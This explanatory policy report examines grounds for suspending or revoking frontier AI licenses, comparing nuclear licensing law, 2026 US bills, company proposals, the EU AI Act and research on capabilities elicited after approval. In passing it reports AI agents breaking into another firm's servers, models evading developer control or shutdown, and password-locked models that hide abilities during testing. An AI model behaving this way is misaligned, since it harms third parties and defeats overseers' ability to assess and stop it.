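# Grounds for suspending or revoking a frontier AI license after it is granted

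## What a frontier AI license is and what can reopen it

A frontier AI license would be a government permission that a company must have before it can lawfully train, release or internally use a frontier model. Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems near the limit of current capability, and bills often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments already license reactors, aircraft designs, new drugs and banks in this way. The applicant submits evidence, a regulator judges it, and the activity stays illegal until the regulator approves it. Most writing about AI licensing deals with that first decision. A regulator also needs rules that set out the grounds for suspending, narrowing or ending a license if the decision later starts to look wrong.

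The United States had no frontier AI license in late 2026. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States*, his survey of frontier AI safety rules, that Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let the government suspend or shut down a dangerous system. But the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary only on paper. The administration had not published that framework by mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

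A register is weaker than a license. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, and may take enforcement action against those that don't. But the state does not have to find a model safe before its developer can register, so it has no approval to revoke.

### What the license covers

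Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training, and deployment) and notes that a legislature could require a license at any of them. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, OpenAI would need a development license to train a model in one of them, and OpenAI would apply again before offering the model to customers. A single license with conditions covering all three stages would also work, as would a deployment license that takes into account how safely the developer trained the model.

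Smith is interested in where to attach safeguards. That choice matters just as much when a license is revoked, because revocation stops only what the license permitted.

| What the license covers | What revocation stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | All of that company's covered work | Use of copies outside its control |
| A training run | Further training of that model | Use of models the company has already finished |
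| A model's release | Sale or publication to outsiders | Internal use, further training, use of copies already downloaded |
| Internal use | The company's own use of the model, for instance to write code or do research | Storage of the model, with the risk of theft |

A release license is the most familiar design, since it resembles the approval of a drug for sale, but it leaves the widest gaps. Smith worries that a competing country could steal a model from a badly secured computing cluster before the developer applied to deploy it. Internal use is the other gap. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval modeled on aircraft certification, grades the obstacles to such a regime as shallow, blurry or deep, and counts unsanctioned deployment among the deep ones. A firm could copy a model as soon as the supervised training run ends and quietly put it to work for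 its own engineers. If the law licenses only public release, this would not be a violation. Drafters seem to have noticed this gap, since a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 names development, deployment and internal use separately, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Revocation is even less effective once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can download and modify them, and revoking the license does not affect those copies. The decision to license such a model is therefore final in practice.

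These questions are part of an older dispute, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes, over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Advocates of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of model-based rules want to put the burden on developers rather than users. Under use-based rules, a regulator can withdraw permission for one use and leave the others in place, whereas revoking a model's license cuts off legitimate and malicious users alike, unless the license also allows a narrower measure.

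### Suspension, revocation, modification and non-renewal

A suspension temporarily halts some or all of what a license permits, and the developer can resume without applying again once it is lifted. Revocation ends the license, so a developer that wants to continue must start over with a new application. Modification changes the license's terms. For example, a regulator might leave a model on sale but forbid its unsupervised use on live computer networks, or restrict it to vetted customers.

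Non-renewal is possible only where a license has an end date. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, because a regulator must ordinarily establish a ground to revoke a license but can ask the developer to make a new case for safety before renewing one. *Certified Safe* does not require regular renewal. It relies on repeated tests, incident reports and inspections, after which the regulator may suspend the certificate, revoke it or impose a fine. The think tank Third Way wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible.

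The length of a halt may matter more to a developer than whether it is legally a suspension or a revocation. If a developer planned to replace a model in five months, suspending it for six has the same practical effect as revoking its license.

### An approval dated to one day

A regulator grants every license based on what it knows at the time. AI is unusual in that this knowledge can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people may become able to do more with it.

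Under *Certified Safe*, the applicant runs an agreed set of experiments using elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The elicitation should match what people could do in the planned deployment. This is reasonable, but it ties the result to the methods known at the time. Someone may later find a better prompt or build better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The simplest scaffolding runs the model many times and submits only the best answer. Users also arrive in numbers and with purposes that no test team imagined. The effectiveness of safeguards changes too, because attackers learn to get round them and the developer keeps adjusting the model after release.

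Smith thinks many carefully evaluated models will likely still turn out to have unknown capabilities and vulnerabilities. Airliners can also have hidden faults that inspectors find years later. But unlike an old airframe, an existing model can become much more capable when someone publishes new software that works with it.

Changes after a license is granted don't always count against the developer. Defenses improve, and a capability that seemed alarming may be freely available elsewhere within months. Regulators who reopen a license should therefore be able to loosen its conditions as well as tighten them.

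### Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act

Congress faced a version of this problem in 1954, when it set the terms for private nuclear facilities. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title as 42 U.S.C. 2236, gives four grounds on which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may revoke a license:

- a "material false statement" in the application or in a statement of fact that the Commission required;
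- conditions that come to light through the application or "any report, record, or inspection or other means", and that "would warrant the Commission to refuse to grant a license on an original application";
- failure to build or operate the facility as the permit, the license or the technical specifications require;
- violation of the Act or of any Commission regulation.

The list transfers well to AI. The equivalent of the reactor application is a safety submission, which contains the evaluations, risk assessments and arguments that a developer gives the regulator. An invented test result would be a false statement, and so would a genuine result from the wrong model. *Certified Safe* discusses "model substitution", in which a firm certifies one model and deploys another, and password-locked models, which imitate a weaker system until someone enters the password. It compares them with Volkswagen's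 "defeat devices", which cut the emissions of 11 million vehicles in laboratory tests but not on the road. Omissions are harder to classify, and courts have had to decide when silence amounts to a material false statement.

The ground of later-revealed conditions matters most for AI, because it requires no fault. Even if a developer tested honestly and well, the regulator may later learn something that would have led it to refuse the license. Two points in the wording would cause trouble. The first is the word "revealed". If new scaffolding appears in March and makes a January model dangerous, one can argue that it revealed a capability already latent in the weights, but a developer's lawyers would argue that it created a new condition. An AI statute should settle the matter explicitly. The second is whether the hypothetical original application is judged by January's standard or today's.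 If it is today's, a regulator could impose stricter requirements indirectly by treating every old license as defective. The Act handles such changes separately, in section 187, which makes the terms of all licenses subject to change when Congress amends the Act or the Commission issues new rules.

Failure to operate as licensed and violation of the law overlap, but they differ in where the duty comes from. A developer that switches off the misuse monitoring its license requires has breached its license, while one that reports an incident after the statutory deadline has broken a rule that applies to everyone. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator issues a "model deployment card" that sets out the authorized conditions of deployment and makes all other deployment illegal. Such a card makes a breach easier to prove, but it may not help the regulator detect one.

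The Commission need not act even when a ground is proven, because the statute provides only that a license "may be revoked". A Commission regulation on nuclear material, reproduced by FindLaw, also allows suspension or modification on the same grounds. After revocation, the U.S. Code lets the Commission retake the nuclear material and, where public convenience and necessity require it, order someone to keep a facility running, with compensation to the owner. An AI statute would need to specify who keeps the weights and what happens to services that depend on the model.

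Section 186 treats an accident as evidence that there may be grounds for suspending or revoking a license, not as a ground in itself. If a company's AI agents attacked another firm's servers, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, investigators might find that the company had overstated its containment measures to the regulator, that the agents had an ability nobody had tested for, or that engineers had ignored a security condition. Each finding would support one of the grounds above. Investigators might also find none of these, for instance if a customer misused a model in a way that the regulator had foreseen and accepted when it granted the license. The regulator would then have learned nothing that undermines its approval, even though the harm was real.

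An incident alone is grounds for suspending or revoking a license only if legislators make it so, for example by ordering a halt after any event above a stated severity until investigators report. Legislators can also let regulators act without showing fault or past harm. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

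### A license in January, a finding in April

Suppose that in January a regulator licenses a model for release, based on a submission stating that it cannot break into a defended corporate network without expert help. In April, outside researchers put the same model inside new scaffolding, and it breaks in on six of twenty attempts.

The regulator must first decide whether the finding is material, meaning important enough to affect its decision. It may not be if the researchers' network had only token defenses. If the developer saw a similar result in December and left it out, the omission is material provided the regulator would have refused the license or required tighter safeguards had it known. A wrong date on the test report is not material.

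Suppose the license also required a retest every quarter, and the developer skipped the one due in March. The developer could run that test within two weeks, so a regulator might reasonably allow a cure period, meaning time to correct a breach before the regulator acts against the license. Section 186 refers the Commission to a general rule of US administrative law, section 558(c) of title 5, which ordinarily gives a licensee written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the breach was willful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A cure period is poorly suited to the April finding, because the developer can add safeguards but cannot correct the fact that the model is able to do this.

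The regulator's next step depends on how much the law has decided in advance. An automatic trigger might, for example, require suspension when the success rate exceeds 25 percent. Six successes out of twenty would then be enough, and the dispute would move to whether the researchers ran the test properly. Chance alone could set off the trigger, because a model with a true success rate of 20 percent would still succeed six or more times in about one in five sets of twenty attempts. If the law leaves the decision to the regulator, the regulator can repeat the test, or restrict the model to vetted security firms while it decides. It can also give in to pressure, stall, or punish a company it dislikes. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute makes this last complaint about current US practice, in which no stated threshold marks when a company has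 failed its commitments and the executive need not publish its reasoning.

The results of such choices are hard to establish directly because there is no long record of revoked AI licenses. Bills and statutes show which grounds legislators favor, though not how a regulator would use them. Experiments can measure how much more an unchanged model can do with later methods. The US government's halt to two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a single case, and it came under export controls rather than a license. The incidents of 2026 can be used to check whether legal definitions cover the events they should. Court decisions and the files of nuclear, aviation, drug and banking regulators cover decades, but for technologies that mostly change more slowly. Economic theory can explain why a rule might work better than a judgment call, but it does not measure how much better. *Certified Safe* cites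 two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, a run that ended with a midair collision over Washington in January 2025. That figure is evidence that aviation safety as a whole worked well, but it does not separate the effect of the power to ground an aircraft from that of the original certification, the pilots' training or air traffic control.

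## The grounds written into AI bills, laws and proposals

Early proposals for regulating frontier AI, in 2023 and 2024, mostly assumed that developers would need a license and were vague about the grounds for revoking it. The American bills of 2026 specify far more exactly when the government may stop a model, but they don't require a license. Under these bills, developers could build and release models without approval until an official or a judge ordered a halt.

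### Early licensing proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke licenses and would enforce safety standards, but Altman did not list grounds for revocation. OpenAI also openly advocated licenses for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules.

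In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework in which an independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose models. A license would depend on the developer maintaining programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. A lapse in one of these programs would presumably put the license at risk, but the senators did not specify how serious the lapse had to be. They also did not specify what should happen if a developer maintained every program but the model still proved dangerous.

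The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in 2024 with a model bill that combined permits for the riskiest systems with emergency powers to halt them. *Certified Safe*, also from 2024, proposes continuing tests and inspections. Of the early designs, it is the clearest about what happens after approval.

State legislators were meanwhile moving away from shutdown requirements. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. A CSIS analysis covering developments through June 2026 concluded that the kill switch had lost support, but members of Congress revived the idea within a month.

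### The texts in December 2026

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Neither bill had become law by the start of December.

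LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, which the original would override. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on. None of the reported changes would alter the finding required for a suspension.

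The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and Anthropic's representatives circulated a draft bill in October. The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and its Article 93 gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models.

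| Text | Who acts | Ground | Threshold | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from listed causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Temporary suspension or restriction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | For harmful conduct, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; none for the other types | Proportionate action, up to shutdown |
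| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from listed causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Suspension |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | None | Testing before release, with no power to block |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Non-compliance or systemic risk | No casualty or damage figure | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

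### The finding in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work with the model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

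- gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule does not cover harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms in unconnected thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold. The government could still prosecute whoever was responsible, but it could not use section 8 to stop the model.

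The word "imminent" limits the bill less than one might expect, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This requires the risk to be present, rather than the deaths. A government lawyer could argue that a model with a foreseeable and material chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack presents that risk today, even if nobody is known to be planning one. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the definition without resolving the question.

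Under the government's reading, section 8 could cover a dangerous capability discovered months after release, much as the Atomic Energy Act covers conditions revealed after a reactor is licensed. The developer's reading would limit the section to little more than emergencies already under way.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts behind it. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, a technical assessment using them must come first. In an urgent case, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before any of these steps is complete.

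An order can cover only certain customers, uses or means of access, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. The regulator in the earlier example could restrict the network-breaking model to vetted security firms, but it would have to make the same finding as for a total halt.

### Modified and derived models

An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to the model it names and, unless the order provides otherwise, to any model made by altering that model's weights. Examples of such alterations are fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) and merging with another model. Without this clause, a company could briefly fine-tune a suspended model, rename it and sell it again.

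A separate clause covers derived models, meaning those trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This clause could be much more disruptive because developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of an old one, so an order against the current model could freeze work on its replacement. The Secretary has to make a finding only about the model named in the order, so this could happen even if the replacement had better safeguards and nobody had found anything wrong with it.

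The derived-model clause applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order. If a company finished training a smaller model on the original model's outputs the day before it received the order, the order would not cover the smaller model unless the Secretary amended it to name that model. The clause on altered weights has no such cutoff.

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Someone who has already downloaded published weights and is modifying them alone does not seem to fall into any of these groups. The clauses therefore work best against a developer that still controls its model.

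### When an order has to end

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe a corrective action if one would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those criteria or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary may summarily refuse a repeat application that is not based on new facts.

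Because meeting an order's criteria is enough to have it lifted, a carelessly drafted order could force the government to lift it too early. Suppose an order tells a developer to block a particular jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. The developer blocks it, and researchers find a second one the same week. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift the first order and justify a new one. A better order would set a test result the model has to achieve and let the developer choose the fix.

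These clauses favor the developer more than revoking a license would. Under section 8, orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, and the government must make a new finding to renew a final order. The bill has no equivalent of revocation because the developer never needed permission.

Section 8 would also bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model by other means on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bar applies only to that ground, so an agency worried about a smaller danger could still use any other statute available to it, perhaps one with fewer protections for the developer. Officials would then have a reason to describe a danger as serious but not catastrophic.

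### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Three of the four incident types, including a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, involve no injury or loss.

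The two House bills differ on when the government may act and how much harm must be at stake. The FRONTIER Act permits a halt before any incident, but only if the potential harm is enormous. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, though a fairly small one is enough. Under that act, Homeland Security could not order a halt just because a laboratory discovered that its model could design a new pathogen.

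The Kill Switch Act may not cover some new models when they are first released. It applies to a company only if the company offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means a particular model, one released in January would have no earnings from the previous year and would not be covered during its first months, when people know least about it. If it means all the company's covered systems together, an established developer's new model is covered from the start. The bill tells the department to update the definitions of coverage by rule, so officials could fix this.

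The Kill Switch Act omits the limits that the FRONTIER Act places on an order. It sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for lifting one, so a developer might not know what would let it start again. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this does not pause the order, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

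### What the companies propose

Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer causes. Reuters, citing Politico, reported on 16 October that these are the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's controls. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

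Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the order afterward. Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. Anthropic's version would better protect a developer from a vindictive administration, but it would take longer when hours matter. A judge can move fast in an emergency, but would have to rely heavily on technical evidence from the department making the request.

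The draft bill looks narrower than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that framework as an aviation-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. According to Politico, a failed test would not be enough under the draft bill unless it also showed an imminent risk above the threshold. Anthropic's spokesperson still told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

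OpenAI has moved further from Altman's 2023 position. Its blueprint would make developers submit models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The blueprint therefore needs no grounds for withdrawing approval, because it requires no approval in the first place. Khan points out that the force of the evaluation requirement depends on whether the center has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The blueprint falls back on legal liability for severe harm, which it states as a principle without working out a standard.

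### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 works differently from the American texts. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model do any of the following, where "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation and copyright;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if a Commission evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
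- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request from the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any resulting commitments binding. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

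Oddly, the EU text requires an evaluation for mitigation measures but sets no specific ground for withdrawal or recall, which are much harsher. Those measures depend on the general words "necessary and appropriate" and on the EU law principle that official measures must be proportionate. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, since it would have to defend its decision in court, but the text gives it more discretion than any of the American bills gives a US official.

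The Act also covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. CSIS contrasts this with the American frontier bills it compared, which all define catastrophe by high thresholds for deaths or economic damage.

### A false submission, a missed test and a new capability

To check which of the four grounds lead to a halt, suppose that the developer of the January model from the earlier example left out the December result and skipped the March test, and that outside researchers found the new capability in April.

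| Text | Capability found later | Serious incident | Breach of a duty | False or incomplete submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Halt, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | The same test applies | Fine; possible court order | Fine; possible court order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No halt | Halt, if it is a listed incident | Fine; possible court order | No separate provision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Halt, if the risk is above the threshold and imminent | The same test applies | No halt reported | No halt reported |
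| OpenAI's blueprint | No halt | No halt | No halt | No halt |
| EU AI Act | Mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | The same powers, if the incident reveals a risk | Request to comply; fine | Fine; may prompt an evaluation |

In the US bills, the power to suspend a model generally covers imminent danger but not a false submission or an ordinary breach. The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception because it applies to incidents whether or not any danger remains.

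Omitting the December result could violate the FRONTIER Act, which would require a developer to publish its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model, and would forbid it from knowingly giving a false impression of them. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance". Because the report is due by release, the government might persuade a judge to stop sales until the developer publishes an accurate one. The bill does not mention stopping sales, and a judge might order only a correction.

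Even if the government won, the halt might be short. Once the developer published a corrected report admitting that its model could break into corporate networks, it would have complied and could resume selling the model. Under a license, the regulator can ask whether it would have approved the model had it known the truth. It could not ask this under the FRONTIER Act, which has no approval step.

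The bill would license outside evaluators to assess the largest developers. An evaluator would have to lose its license if its plan were materially misleading, but a developer that misled an evaluator would pay a fine.

The missed March test would also lead to a fine if the developer had promised the test in its published safety framework. The largest developers must follow their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. They also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement looks more like a license, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than safety. The specific penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, for companies that by definition have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.

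April's discovery comes closest to a ground for suspension. If the developer is among the largest, its evaluator must report within seven days of determining that "emergent model capabilities" have invalidated an earlier favorable assessment. The developer must then describe its planned response, and the evaluator gives an opinion on whether it is adequate. The matter goes to the Secretary for a possible emergency order only if the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

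The bill calls a developer's safeguards acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an evaluator concluded that the risk now outweighs the benefits, but not that catastrophe is imminent, the model could stay on sale. A ground like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, which applies to conditions revealed later, would cover such a case.

### How high the threshold should be

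One argument for a high threshold is that a shutdown can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on the model, and even a limited order can affect people it wasn't aimed at. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

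The other worry is that an administration that can halt a model for any breach can use a minor one, such as a late form, to threaten a company for political reasons. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act may be partly a response to this. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an essay crossposted from the Canary Institute's website, guesses that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch.

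The same essay gives the best account of how a high threshold could make the government act too late. Only the evaluators of the largest developers, roughly five companies, must refer a danger to the Secretary. Reports about other developers go to a lower official who has no duty to pass them on. The bill also provides no subpoena power to investigate those reports, so the Secretary may have trouble gathering the facts needed for a finding. The Secretary has no duty to act, however strong the evidence, so it is unclear from the text whether an official facing a powerful company would use the power.

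A high threshold makes sense for an order that shuts a model down completely, especially one issued before a hearing, but it is harder to defend for an order that disables a single feature or requires another test. The Kill Switch Act lists milder steps for the department to consider when it writes its rules, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Companies would have to be able to take these steps when there was evidence of a credible risk, but the government could order those steps only after an incident.

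A statute could let a regulator order lesser steps, such as restricting a model to vetted customers, on weaker evidence and reserve a full halt for catastrophic risk. This would address much of the complaint about delay but would give officials more occasions to interfere. Restricting a model to vetted customers could still eliminate most of its revenue, so the developer would need the written reasons and prompt review that the FRONTIER Act provides for larger orders.

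## Experiments on capabilities found after approval

None of the American bills would let the government reopen a decision merely because a later test found a model more capable than the first test did. Whether they should depends partly on how often this happens and how large the difference is. Researchers have measured the difference by testing the same model in different ways. Most of their experiments use mathematics, puzzles and programming, so they are good evidence of how much a score can change but weaker evidence of how much harm would follow.

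### Why a test score is a lower bound

When a model breaks into a test network, the developer learns that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that amount of computation. Nobody can try every possible method, so the highest score found in testing is only a lower bound on the highest score the model could achieve.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. This definition makes it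 very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since someone may still find a better prompt.

The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A model's score can be too high if it saw the answers during training or cheated. A regulator therefore needs to know how testers got a higher score before treating it as the discovery of a new capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model omits the elicitation method, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

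### Discoveries and modifications

The measured danger of an approved model can rise in four ways:

- someone runs a better test on the same weights, for instance with more computation;
- someone builds new scaffolding around the model;
- a customer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights, fine-tunes the model;
- the developer substitutes a new checkpoint (a later version of the weights) and keeps the old name.

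A capability found with a better test is clearly a discovery, and a new checkpoint is clearly a modification. How to classify the other two cases depends on who did the work and what the license already allowed.

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria. A developer would have to publish a new report by the time it deployed the modified model.

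| What happened | Weights | Discovery or modification | New report under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better test | Unchanged | Discovery | No |
| New scaffolding | Unchanged | Discovery if outsiders built it; modification if the developer ships it | Only if it is a significant new feature |
| Fine-tuning by others | Changed by the user | Discovery, if the license already allowed fine-tuning | When the developer first enables fine-tuning or releases the weights |
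| New checkpoint | Changed by the developer | Modification | Probably, though the definition is unclear |

The last row is unclear because the definition covers changes in deployment and does not mention the weights. A developer could argue that a retrained model, offered to the same customers through the same interface, is deployed as before. But the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with "other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining counts. The government could also argue that the checkpoint is a new model, which needs a report anyway.

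Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, two checkpoints both called Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. A license issued to "Mythos Preview" would have covered both checkpoints, so a license should identify the exact weights, perhaps by a cryptographic fingerprint.

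Retesting every small update in full would be wasteful. The research organization METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain severe risks. It later applied that judgment to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it found no risk-critical changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. A regulator could accept similar reasoning for minor checkpoints, provided it compares each one with the last model it tested in full. Otherwise, a series of small updates could add up to a large untested change.

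The distinction between discovering a capability and modifying a model matters mainly for timing. The law can require a test before a modification because the developer knows when it is about to make one. But anyone can discover a capability in an approved model at any time, so the law also needs a ground for reopening the approval afterward.

### Early measurements of hidden capability

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed fourteen ways of improving a finished model. A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of ten points on a reading test, so they converted each gain into extra training computation. The conversion has four steps:

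1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) measures the gain from enhancing an already trained model by how much more training computation would produce the same improvement. If the enhanced model does as well as one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any extra training the enhancements needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run.

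| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Running it as an agent that can plan and retry | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
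| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a second model rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. A high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. Many agent tasks have no meaningful figure, since the bare model could not attempt them at any size. Most of the gains are also narrow, so a model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and not much else.

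Laws that define frontier models by training computation can miss capabilities added after training. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ would be exempt, even if a later enhancement improved its performance on one task as much as five times the training computation would, to the level of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The bill counts fine-tuning by the developer toward the total, but not scaffolding.

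Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can recover a model's hidden abilities. They trained models of about seven billion parameters to perform well only when given a password, then tried to recover that performance without it. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance, however many the researchers used.

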